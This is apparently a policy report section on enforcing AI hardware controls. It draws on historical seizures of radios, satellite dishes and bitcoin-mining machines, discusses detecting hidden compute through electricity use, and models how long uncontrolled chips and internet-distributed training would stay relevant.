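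The remaining cards are much more like guns for a ruler who wants to keep chatbots from dissidents, because each card is useful by itself. An 80% completion rate would leave two million households able to do what the ruler forbade.

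## Seizures of radios, satellite dishes and mining machines

Past crackdowns on other equipment help to test whether an authoritarian state could deal with existing AI hardware simply by confiscating it. Canadian gun owners could ignore a deadline because their government was not rushing to search their homes. Other states have offered no compensation for banned equipment and threatened anyone who kept it. German occupiers did this with radios during the Second World War, and Iran has done it with satellite dishes since the 1990s. China closed its cryptocurrency mines in 2021.

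### Radios in occupied Norway

Germany invaded Norway in April 1940. In May, Norwegian police acting on German orders made the first radio seizures, taking radios that belonged to Jews. Statistics Norway's *Jewish persecution during World War II* describes the telegraph service's register as an apparently innocent record that proved useful to the occupiers. A register of chips could also pass to a worse government, which is a reason to record no more than the authority needs.

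*August 1941*, a timeline of the occupation, dates the general seizure of radios in Norway to 2 August 1941. Only members of Nasjonal Samling, the Norwegian fascist party, could keep theirs. The state had a recent count of licensed owners, since Statistics Norway's historical tables include the number of radio licences on 1 July.

Collection in Oslo came later. The local order, reproduced in Societies Under German Occupation's *Decree on handing in radios in the Oslo and Aker police district* (2023), is dated 10 September 1941. Two weeks later, King Haakon 7 could still address Oslo's listeners from London in *Før radioen blir stjålet* (1941) ("Before the radio is stolen"). Owners in the city had plenty of time to hide their radios.

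By taking the radios, the occupiers also lost listeners for their own propaganda. In *De vil forsøke å mørklegge landet åndelig*, the exiled prime minister, Nygaardsvold (1941), reminded BBC listeners that the Germans had launched their own Norwegian broadcasts with great fanfare and had even planned to get their radio magazine into every listener's home. A ruler who seized GPUs might similarly lose some of what AI could do for the state or the economy.

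In October 1942 Josef Terboven, Germany's commissioner in Norway, announced the death penalty for listening to illegal radios or reading illegal newspapers, according to the timeline *October 1942*. He evidently still considered secret listening a problem more than a year after the seizure. A photograph on wiumlie.no shows Norwegians gathered round a hidden set to hear the news from London, though it doesn't show how many others did the same.

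### Radios in the occupied Netherlands

The Dutch seizure is easier to measure. The occupiers banned the sale of radios in December 1941 and ordered the population to hand them in on 13 May 1943. *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte*, a page about the order, says that 1.2 million sets were due and that the Germans got 840,000. tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *Blessed radio* puts the number at some 800,000. The completion rate was therefore about two-thirds:

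840,000 ÷ 1,200,000 = 70%

800,000 ÷ 1,200,000 = 67%

The total of 1.2 million may not be exact. The Netherlands had no radio register for most of the 1930s. According to a newspaper item from that decade, kept by the National Library of New Zealand, statisticians counted owners through the membership of broadcasting associations. They found about 281,000 and guessed that at least 100,000 more belonged to no association. The occupiers introduced a compulsory listening licence in 1941, so they probably had better records by the time of the seizure. Those records would still omit anyone who had avoided the licence.

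Some of the sets that people handed in may also have been worthless. In *Typiste, 28 jaar*, a diary in the Dutch digital library DBNL, an Amsterdam typist wrote on 4 June 1943 that the newspapers kept printing threats, warning readers against trading in old radios and insisting that the sets they handed in must work. Owners were probably buying junk sets to hand in while they kept their good ones. People ordered to hand in GPUs could do the same.

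The typist's household had decided to hand in nothing, not even an old set. She thought officials had too much paperwork to sort through, and she would reconsider only if the checks were strict by the time they reached the letter S. She seems to have expected officials to work alphabetically, which would give her time to see what happened to other people first.

People who kept a radio risked high fines and worse, according to Crypto Museum, a Dutch site on the history of communications equipment. In August 1943 the Wanganui Chronicle's *NAZI POLICE RAIDS* (1943) reported that raids in Dutch cities had led to so many arrests, for hiding radios and for hiding people, that the public must be practically ignoring German orders. The surrender of 800,000 sets contradicts that claim, which came from an Allied newspaper in wartime. But the newspaper's observation that the raids reached only a small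 part of the population is plausible, and fits the typist's judgement that she could risk waiting.

People who kept radios hid them in cupboards or under the floorboards. Others built simple receivers at home, which no count of pre-war sets would include. The number of illegal news bulletins grew enormously from 1943. Through these bulletins, one hidden radio could supply news to hundreds of readers, so taking 70% of the sets probably reduced the spread of foreign news by much less than 70%. Many people could likewise use one hidden GPU to answer questions, although they would need some way to reach it.

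After the seizure, the only people who could still listen officially were radio owners with a special licence and subscribers to wired radio, which brought programmes into the home by cable. Wired radio had nearly 300,000 subscribers before the war. They could hear only what the operator sent down the wire, so the occupiers did not need to collect their equipment. A ruler today could similarly allow chatbots that run in a supervised data centre while banning the hardware needed to run one at home.

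### Satellite dishes in Iran

Iran bans equipment for receiving satellite television because its rulers object to foreign programmes. In July 2016 the Basij, a paramilitary force, bulldozed what officials said were 100,000 dishes and receivers in Tehran. Dawn's *Iran destroys 100,000 satellite dishes* quotes the Basij's commander, Mohammad Reza Naghdi, as saying that a million Iranians had already given up their equipment voluntarily. Some of them may have been coerced, since Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that the Basij regularly broke into neighbourhoods to seize dishes.

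Whatever the true number of dishes removed, it was small compared with the number in use. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did Iran destroy 100,000 satellite dishes?*, Iran's culture minister, Ali Jannati, said that 70% of Iranians had dishes. Iran had about 24 million households at the time, which implies roughly 17 million with a dish. The 100,000 destroyed were about 0.6% of that. Even a million would be only 6%, and households could have replaced the dishes they gave up.

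Advanced Television's *Iran bulldozes 100,000 satellite dishes* (2016) gives the maximum fine as $2,800. Suppose the Basij seized 100,000 dishes every year and every owner paid the full amount. The average cost to a household with a dish would then be about $16 a year:

100,000 ÷ 17,000,000 × $2,800 = $16

This is probably less than many families would pay for foreign television. Fines were once much lower. A collection of reports published by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, puts the usual range in 2007 at $120 to $360, and mentions a 2006 bill to raise fines from £60 to more than £3,000. Heavier fines do not seem to have stopped people from using satellite dishes, since most homes had one ten years later.

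A dish is a curved piece of metal that a small workshop can make, so a seized one is easy to replace. It is also easy to see, because it has to point at the sky. Iranian police could therefore find the dishes, but there were too many to collect, and some of the government didn't want them collected. Jannati called for a change in the law, and President Hassan Rouhani considered the ban unnecessary.

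Iran also jammed satellite signals, as the Germans had jammed the BBC. Jamming blocks reception on every receiver in an area at once, including hidden ones. A state has no equivalent for a GPU whose owner has already downloaded a model. It could block further downloads, but the copy on the owner's disk would keep working.

### How outsiders can count mining machines

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest case to a seizure of AI hardware, because the banned machines were computers. Bitcoin is a digital currency, and a worldwide network of computers keeps the record of its payments. The owners of these computers, called miners, compete to guess a number that fits a rule, and the winner adds the next batch of payments to the record and receives new bitcoins. Most miners use chips that can do nothing else, so their machines could not run a chatbot. But like AI servers, the machines are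 valuable and easy to transport, and they use a lot of electricity.

Outsiders can calculate how much mining is going on in the world. The Bitcoin software regularly adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that someone wins about every ten minutes. On average, the number of guesses needed is the difficulty multiplied by 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. At a difficulty of 20 trillion, the network must be making about 143 billion billion guesses per second, or 143 exahashes per second (EH/s):

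20 trillion × 4.3 billion ÷ 600 seconds = 143 EH/s

If wins then come only every 15 minutes, the rate has fallen to about 95 EH/s, so a third of the computing power must have gone offline.

This calculation doesn't show where the machines are. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the winnings. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) explains that only the pool can infer a miner's location, using the miner's connection to the pool's server. The university's Centre for Alternative Finance therefore asked pools for their data.

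### China's share before and after the ban

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed that China was already losing its dominance in bitcoin mining before the government acted in June 2021. Later figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), but Cambridge's map stops in January 2022. The most recent estimates are from Hashrate Index, a site run by the mining company Luxor, in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025) and *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026).

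| Date | China's estimated share of world mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | Rauchs |
| July and August 2021 | Near zero | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

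The fall to zero and the leap to 22% a month later are hard to believe. The Cambridge researchers acknowledged that nobody could build that many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, but had used foreign proxy servers to make their machines appear to be in other countries until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Distant proxies also cost miners money, because a slow connection can make a winning guess arrive too late.

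The same trick distorts the figures for other countries. Cambridge's data gave Germany 3% of world mining and Ireland 2%, though the researchers knew of no significant mines in either. The sample was also limited, since the four pools that took part in 2021 covered only about 37% of the network, and miners in other pools may have behaved differently.

The total rate provides a rough check. Citi Newsroom reports Cambridge's finding that world mining initially fell by 38%. If China had 46 of every 100 units before the ban, its share in April, and nobody elsewhere switched machines off, then China lost at least 38 units and kept at most 8. Those 8 would be about 13% of the 62 units still running worldwide. Hidden mining at the low point was therefore probably above zero but well below the 22% reported in September. Some Chinese miners must have switched off for a few weeks and then started again.

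By January 2022 China's 21% share was about 40 EH/s. Its share before the ban was probably around 70 EH/s, so a little over half of that capacity had stayed online or returned within seven months.

Hashrate Index uses a different method from Cambridge, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of certain firmware. Luxor, which runs Hashrate Index, sells services to miners and has not published enough for outsiders to check how it weights these sources. It estimates China's hashrate in mid-2026 at 115 EH/s, nearly as much as the whole world's in August 2021. Machines have become much more efficient since then, so China's hidden miners have probably bought new ones under the ban.

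Firms in Cambridge's 2024 survey used 7.3 gigawatts to produce 268 EH/s. If Chinese miners are about as efficient, they are drawing roughly 3 gigawatts:

115 ÷ 268 × 7.3 gigawatts = 3.1 gigawatts

That would run about 2.4 million H100s with their servers. If the estimate is even half right, China, a powerful state with an extensive police force, has failed for five years to shut down an enormous amount of illegal computing. Local officials may have tolerated some of it. The Chinese authorities are still trying. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) mentions rumours of police raids, and Philpot attributes part of the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. Low Bitcoin prices have also made many older machines unprofitable everywhere.

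Miners can hide by scattering small sites around the country and using electricity from outside the grid, because each machine can guess by itself. A large AI training run is harder to hide this way because it needs its chips close together. However, miners have to send their results to a public network to get paid, which lets a government estimate the total amount of mining. It would have no similar way to measure secret AI computing, so it might not know how much it had missed.

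### Where the mining machines went

Many Chinese miners moved their machines abroad. They already had experience transporting them, because every year before the ban miners hauled equipment from Xinjiang, where power comes mainly from coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season's cheap hydroelectricity. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% over the 2020 rainy season, according to Rauchs.

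The United States' share of world mining rose from 17% in April 2021 to 38% in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share, which had been 8%, reached 18% by August 2021. Kazakhstan borders Xinjiang, and the timing of both increases is consistent with machines having moved out of China, but it doesn't prove that they did, because miners were also buying new ones. By late December, total world mining had almost returned to its level before the ban.

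Kazakhstan then had repeated power cuts. Its government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners, and by mid-2026 the country had dropped out of Hashrate Index's top ten. A ban in one country can thus move the hardware, and the problem of enforcement, to its neighbours.

A ruler who only wants the machines out of the country might be happy to see them exported, but a treaty body would not, because an exported GPU can do the same work elsewhere. The body would need to stop exports before announcing a seizure, or pay owners enough to hand over the chips instead. Smuggling is likely either way, and a few hundred GPUs take up much less room than a warehouse of mining machines.

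### Finding machines by their electricity

Police often find illegal mines because the owners steal electricity. A power company can compare what it sends to a neighbourhood with what the meters there record, and a large gap is a sign that someone has bypassed a meter. In 2021, police and the local power company in Miri, Malaysia, found miners who were stealing electricity, and the police crushed 1,069 of their machines with a steamroller. That same year, police in Tehran seized about 7,000 mining machines from an abandoned factory. A miner who pays for all their electricity is harder to notice, since heavy use alone is not a crime.

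AI chips also turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. That is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, or slightly more than an average American home uses. The table uses this figure for H100s, assumes 400 watts for a gaming card, and leaves out cooling.

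| Hardware | Power | Equivalent in American homes |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 0.4 kW | One-third |
| 16 H100s in one room | 21 kW | 17 |
| 300 H100s in a small building | 390 kW | 325 |
| 10,000 H100s in a data centre | 13 MW | About 11,000 |
| 100,000 H100s in a data centre | 130 MW | About 110,000 |

A single card is practically impossible to detect from its electricity use. Someone who runs a chatbot on it for an hour a day uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours, less than a typical dishwasher cycle. Running it day and night would use 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, which would show on a smart meter but could just as well come from a 1.5-kilowatt heater left on for six or seven hours.

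Sixteen H100s give off as much heat as 14 portable 1.5-kilowatt heaters, which is far too much for an ordinary living room. They also use as much electricity as 17 homes, and a power company would notice if a flat's use suddenly rose to that level. The same load would not stand out in a workshop, a university or an office block.

Large data centres are much easier to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could try to hide a site by generating its own power, but it would still have to get rid of the heat.

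Researchers have proposed several ways to look for hidden sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using infrared images, devices that measure activity on the power grid, and grid data obtained by spies, but notes that smaller sites may require more precise methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests checking the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment, then inspecting suspicious buildings.

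Nobody has yet done a complete search for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million. Epoch looked only for the largest sites and relied on public sources, so a government with access to tax and electricity records should find a much larger share.

New chips are making detection harder. Computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year, so in five and a half years a new site could match 100,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts. Unrestricted chips already in use don't become more efficient, so owners of the oldest hardware have the most heat to hide for the same amount of computing. The used V100 cluster that Cao and colleagues built could draw more than three times as much power as the sixteen H100s it matches in raw speed.

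### Telling training from other work

Power readings can also help at sites that inspectors already know about. When many chips train a model together, they all compute for a moment and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators had claimed to be only running models, with a 1% false alarm rate. It needed only two power readings a second.

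They also tested eight ways to disguise the rhythm, and only one worked. By varying the amount of work in each step as much as possible, an operator could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, an operator using this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model.

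The results depend on simulated power data, and data from real data centres may be messier. The method also requires a meter at the building that houses the cluster, so it could stop the owner of a registered cluster from lying about its use but would not find an unregistered one.

### Whether a state can simply confiscate

| Case | Did the state know the owners? | Could it see the equipment? | Penalty | Replacement and export | What remained |
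|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radios in Norway | Yes, through licences | Not if hidden | Death from October 1942 | Little export | Secret listening |
| Radios in the Netherlands | Mostly | Not if hidden | High fines or worse | Sales banned, some home-made sets | About 30% of known sets |
| Dishes in Iran | No | Yes, on roofs | Fine of up to $2,800 | Easy to replace | Dishes in about 70% of homes |
| Mining machines in China | Large sites only | Through electricity use | Closure | Easy to export, new machines still available | About 21% of world mining after seven months |

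An authoritarian state can confiscate a great deal of hardware. The Germans seized most Dutch radios within months, and China shut down the mining industry that operated openly there in a few weeks. A large data centre is even less likely to escape, because it needs a huge power supply that the state can cut off. For example, mining in Iran fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s in 2026 after American and Israeli strikes damaged the power system, a far sharper drop than the raids on satellite dishes achieved.

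Seizing hardware from homes is harder because it takes so many searches. Suppose ten million households in a country of 50 million homes have a gaming card, and the state assigns 10,000 officers to look for them. If the officers worked in pairs and each pair searched five homes a day, they could search 25,000 homes daily. They would finish in 400 days if they had a complete list of owners, but would otherwise need five and a half years to search every home. During those years, people could move their cards to homes that the officers had already searched.

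A ruler might not need to search everyone. The seizure of Jewish-owned radios in Norway began more than a year before the general seizure, and police today could similarly start with the homes of known dissidents. This approach would miss anyone the police didn't yet suspect, including people who turned against the government later.

Rulers also tend to exempt their own side. Norwegian fascists kept their radios, and Venezuela's mining grew by about a fifth in early 2026 even as its government reaffirmed a total ban. Philpot reports that the state runs most of the machines, while the police pursue private miners who use the residential grid. A ruler who wanted a monopoly on AI would do much the same, and could use seized GPUs in government data centres. Under a treaty, other countries would have to make sure that a state did not use the chips it confiscated for its own secret project.

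## Calculations of how long unrestricted hardware would matter

Updates, buybacks and confiscation would all leave some old hardware outside an authority's control. A model with four inputs roughly estimates how long that hardware would stay useful. The model is original to this report, not a published forecast, and is simple enough to redo with other numbers.

### Four inputs and three measures

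Suppose that from a certain day every new chip has a control that works, and that nobody alters or collects the old chips. The inputs are:

- s, the share of the old capacity that survives each year
- g, the factor by which the world's total capacity grows each year
- a, the factor by which the computing needed for a fixed result falls each year as algorithms improve
- d, the number of years before controlled chips go on sale

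Each year the old capacity shrinks to s times its previous size, while the total grows to g times its previous size. After t years:

old chips' share of world capacity = (s ÷ g)^t

old capacity that still works = s^t

old chips' power to reach a fixed result, compared with the start = (s × a)^t

The third formula combines two opposing trends. The old chips can do less computing as more of them fail, but better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result.

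Take s = 0.9, g = 2.5 and a = 3. After three years:

(0.9 ÷ 2.5)^3 = 0.047, or about 5% of world capacity

0.9^3 = 0.73, or 73% of the old capacity

(0.9 × 3)^3 = 19.7, or about 20 times the original power to reach a fixed result

These figures all describe the same chips, but the first matters most to a ruler who only has to stay ahead of challengers, while the other two matter most to a treaty body. The rough estimate of the old stock for autumn 2026 is about 40 million H100-equivalents. If that is right, 29 million would still work three years later, which is enough for 290 clusters of the size frontier developers typically use.

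The next table repeats the calculation with s = 0.7, so that the old chips disappear much faster.

| Time since controls began | Share of world capacity (s = 0.9 / 0.7) | Old capacity still working (s = 0.9 / 0.7) | Power to reach a fixed result (s = 0.9 / 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36% / 28% | 90% / 70% | 2.7 times / 2.1 times |
| 3 years | 5% / 2% | 73% / 34% | 20 times / 9 times |
| 5 years | 0.6% / 0.2% | 59% / 17% | 143 times / 41 times |

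The share falls quickly because new chips add so much capacity. If the regime also stops computing capacity from growing, g equals 1 and the share falls only as fast as the old chips fail. With s = 0.9, the share is then 73% after three years and takes about 28 years to fall to 5%. With s = 0.7, it is 34% after three years and takes a little over eight years to fall to 5%.

Even g = 1 assumes that makers sell enough controlled chips to replace the old ones that fail. If a treaty closed all the factories, unrestricted chips would make up 100% of a shrinking total until the last one failed. Tighter limits on new chips therefore make the old ones matter more.

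### Growth of total capacity

The figure of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed again recently, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

This is a growth rate for sales, while g is the growth rate of the total. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it, but it can grow faster until then. According to Epoch AI, the world's total stock tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

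Longer series give both higher and lower growth rates. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 3.3-fold a year across all the main chip designers since 2022, and 2.3-fold a year for Nvidia alone since 2019. With s = 0.9, the old chips' share after three years would be 2% at the first rate and 6% at the second, so the choice between them makes little difference. The share would be even lower for running AI agents if capacity for that work kept growing 4.6-fold a year.

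All these rates are for a world without a regime. Some buyers might want fewer chips if each one needed a licence, and a treaty would probably limit large data centres. If these effects lowered g to 1.5, old chips would still make up 22% of world capacity after three years and would take almost six years to fall below 5%.

### Survival of old chips

Setting s to 0.9 assumes that 10% of chips are lost each year. This is slightly pessimistic, since the Titan supercomputer's records imply that about 4% fail each year and Meta's imply at most 9%. Setting s to 0.7 matches the 30% annual loss in *GATE*, which includes obsolescence as well as breakage.

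Epoch AI's series on Nvidia's chips instead assumes an average life of five years, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. That average is roughly midway between two estimates of the time between failures for each GPU, 2.9 years on Titan and about nine in Meta's cluster.

Under that assumption, most chips wear out at around the same age. About 91% would still work after three years, but only 2% after eight. If 10% of the remaining chips were lost each year instead, 73% would still work after three years and 43% after eight. Google's eight-year-old TPUs are fully utilised, which fits the constant rate of loss better.

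When growth is fast, how long old chips survive makes little difference to their share. Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.7 shortens the time until they fall below 5% from 2.9 years to 2.4. Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's growth likewise stayed at 2.3-fold a year whether chips were assumed to last three years or nine. Survival matters far more once growth stops, when the same change in s shortens the time from 28 years to eight.

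### Algorithmic progress

The least certain input is a. The threefold annual improvement is an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite in their treaty draft. Longterm Wiki, a weak source that compiles figures from elsewhere, says the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. With s = 0.9, the old chips' power to reach a fixed result would be four to about 107 times the original after three years.

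Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The *GATE* model describes algorithmic progress with a single number, which, according to its documentation, hides differences between small and large amounts of computing. If a new method saves a lot of computing in the largest training runs but little in small ones, an average of 3 would be too high for a university laboratory with 64 old GPUs.

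Algorithms might largely stop improving under a strict regime. *GATE* assumes that spending on research produces better algorithms, so a would approach 1 as that spending fell toward zero. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the draft treaty would restrict both the chips and the research. With a = 1 and s = 0.9, the old chips' capacity to reach a fixed result falls to 73% of its starting level after three years instead of growing 20-fold.

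But old chips become less dangerous over time only if a is less than 1 ÷ s, which is 1.11 for s = 0.9 and 1.43 for s = 0.7. With the more durable chips (s = 0.9), the regime would have to cut progress from 200% a year to below 11%. It would also have to deal with already published methods that some owners have yet to adopt. A ruler acting alone would be even less likely to succeed, because researchers abroad would keep publishing.

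### Why old chips may miss some of the gains

An algorithm designed for new hardware may save little on an old chip. One example is the *mixture-of-experts* design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, includes a model of this kind called Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. *UberWeb* gives the computation used to train it as 1.3 × 10^24 operations. A conventional model of the same size would need about 31 times as much computation for the same text.

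The saving in computation does not reduce the memory needed to hold the model. At 16 bits per parameter, Trinity Large takes up 800 gigabytes. An owner of 16-gigabyte V100s would need 50 of them to store it and several times as many to train it. The connections between the chips would also have to be fast, because successive tokens may need parameters on different chips.

Number formats cause a similar problem. Developers now save time and memory by training partly with 8-bit numbers, but the V100 has no circuits for fast 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. It also can't run FlashAttention-2. If *a* were only 1.5 for V100s, three years of progress would multiply their power by about 2.5 rather than 20. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how *a* varies with chip age.

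### A check against Nvidia's past generations

In Epoch's Nvidia series, older generations tend to fall below half of total capacity about four years after their introduction. This appears to conflict with the model, in which old chips fall below half in eight months when s = 0.9 and g = 2.5.

The difference comes from when the clock starts. Epoch counts from the first sale of a generation, and Nvidia then goes on selling it for years. The model starts when sales of unrestricted chips end. Nvidia's Volta generation, which includes the V100, allows a fairer comparison because its sales had nearly finished by early 2021, when it supplied 63% of Nvidia's capacity. The model predicts its share two years later:

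63% × (0.9 ÷ 2.5)^2 = 8%

Epoch's series gives 11%. The result is close, and using the 2.3-fold growth that Epoch found for Nvidia would bring it to almost 10%. This agreement mainly supports the model's treatment of growth, because Epoch assumed its failure rates rather than observing them.

The four-year figure better fits a weak rule that required controls only in new designs. Makers could keep selling the old designs, so the unrestricted stock would keep growing for years after the rule took effect.

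### What delay costs, and what a retrofit saves

Until controlled chips are ready, every chip sold joins the unrestricted stock. A delay of d years therefore multiplies that stock by g^d. Ansari cites 18 months to four years for developing the controls. At g = 2.5:

2.5^1.5 = 4.0

2.5^4 = 39

The stock would grow from 40 million H100-equivalents to about 160 million in the first case and nearly 1.6 billion in the second. The second figure may not be realistic, because power shortages might slow growth before then. Even if computing per watt kept improving 1.6-fold a year, the chips would draw something like 160 gigawatts, about 16 times as much as those sold by late 2025.

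The effect of delaying controls depends on whether one measures old chips' share of world capacity or the amount of old hardware still working. Old chips start with 100% of world capacity whenever the controls begin, and their share then falls on the same schedule. For a ruler who cares only about the share, each year of delay therefore postpones the decline by one year. A treaty body concerned with the amount of working hardware would face a stock 2.5 times as large after a one-year delay. That stock would need almost nine extra years to shrink to the same size as it would without the delay at s = 0.9, or about two and a half at s = 0.7.

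The same reasoning favours even an incomplete retrofit. A firmware licence might bring 90% of the old capacity under control. Waiting for chips to fail would take 22 years to reduce uncontrolled capacity by the same amount at s = 0.9, and six and a half years at s = 0.7. This comparison somewhat overstates the retrofit's advantage, because the remaining tenth would include chips held by the owners most determined to refuse it, whereas chips fail regardless of who owns them.

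### Training over the internet

Capacity only matters if owners can use it, and scattered chips have always been hard to combine. But several groups have recently trained language models on computers linked by ordinary internet connections. Researchers usually compare the size of such runs by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

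| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.005% |

The last column gives a comparison with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

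*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what was then the largest training run conducted over the internet. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 20 minutes, then shared the resulting changes with the others. The software sent only the most important changes, rounded to two bits each, which cut the data more than 146-fold. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run on up to 112 H100s.

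The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model of about the same size, scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. The distance between the chips evidently did little to lower the model's performance, though it performed comparably to a model about three years old. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

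Covenant's participants used recent chips. Each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s, so each participant alone would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, or roughly 400 H100-equivalents in total. Someone could repeat the run with one such server in each of 20 rooms, and satellites would not detect any of them. The run stayed below 10^24 operations, where the draft's ban begins, but was well within the range the draft would supervise.

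Pluralis-8B is more relevant to gaming cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained it over 40 days. A card didn't need to hold the whole model, because the system split the layers into seven stages and gave each card one stage. Coordinating programs passed each batch of text through one card per stage and back. Cards with the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their parameters while training continued.

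Agora compresses the data passing between stages about a hundredfold to cope with slow home connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, yet the system achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. Slow home connections are therefore less of a barrier than they used to be, although the organisers set a minimum of 200 megabits a second, which is faster than many households can upload.

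The amount of computing was still small. The reported speed and efficiency imply that the machines had a combined capacity of about 41 H100s at any moment, and that 26 H100s in a data centre could have done the same work. At that pace, the network would need more than four years to perform 10^24 operations and about 2,000 years to match the computing used to train Grok 4.

Adding more cards would help, but nobody has shown that the method works with millions of them. If each card held as many parameters as each one did for Pluralis-8B, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 800 stages instead of seven. With a delay of 40 milliseconds between stages, a batch would take over half a minute to pass through once. The system can process many batches at the same time, but each card that left would affect a much longer chain.

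Open projects like these are also easy to watch. Pluralis ran a single server that approved every machine and a public website that showed where the machines were. Covenant used a public blockchain to reward participants and Cloudflare's commercial storage to exchange data. An authority could shut down the server, order Cloudflare to stop providing storage, or join the run. A group that wanted secrecy would have to recruit people it trusted and hide their traffic, which would limit its size.

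Training runs over the internet are getting bigger, but so are those in data centres. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which came out some 15 months earlier. That is growth of around fivefold a year, the same rate Epoch finds for frontier training since 2020. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that internet runs are catching up.

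### Models on gaming cards

Running a model on old hardware requires no coordination. Epoch AI estimates that one RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, can run open models that match the world's best models from six to 12 months earlier. The estimate is based on benchmark scores. Developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

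Since January 2026, open models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. But the strongest open models are too big for a single graphics card. Kimi K2.6, one of the largest, has a trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they would take up 500 gigabytes, about the memory of 16 RTX 5090s. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that reviews open models, found in May that DeepSeek's V4-Flash was also too demanding for a single card. It rated Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 family the best choice for consumer GPUs.

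Small models have improved quickly. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that within about 18 months one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a much larger open model. He works on local AI and may be optimistic. If he is right, an owner will get a far better chatbot from the same card by downloading a new file. In the mathematical model, *a* is then greater than 1 for someone who has done no research and bought no new hardware.

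The price of running a model with a given level of ability has fallen even faster, by between ninefold and 900-fold a year depending on the level, according to Epoch. Santana Gomes reports a drop of more than 280-fold in under two years for models as good as GPT-3.5. Only part of this decline helps the owner of an old card, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or providers compete. Santana Gomes adds that the steepest declines have been in the cost of running models, while training remains expensive.

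Small models can take a surprising amount of training. *UberWeb* estimates that Alibaba used 1.7 × 10^24 operations to train Qwen3-8B. This is over three times as much as Covenant-72B used, and about 66 times as much as Pluralis-8B, which has nearly the same number of parameters as Qwen3-8B. It also exceeds the draft treaty's training limit, so nobody could legally train another model like Qwen3-8B from scratch by the same method, and AI progress on home computers would probably slow.

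### Ranges for three kinds of work

The ranges below combine the model with evidence on what old chips can do. A range of eight to 28 years is the time the old capacity takes to fall to 5% of its original size, with s = 0.7 for the lower figure and s = 0.9 for the upper.

| Kind of work | How long old chips would matter |
|---|---|
| Keeping up with the largest training runs, if growth continues | 1 to 4 years |
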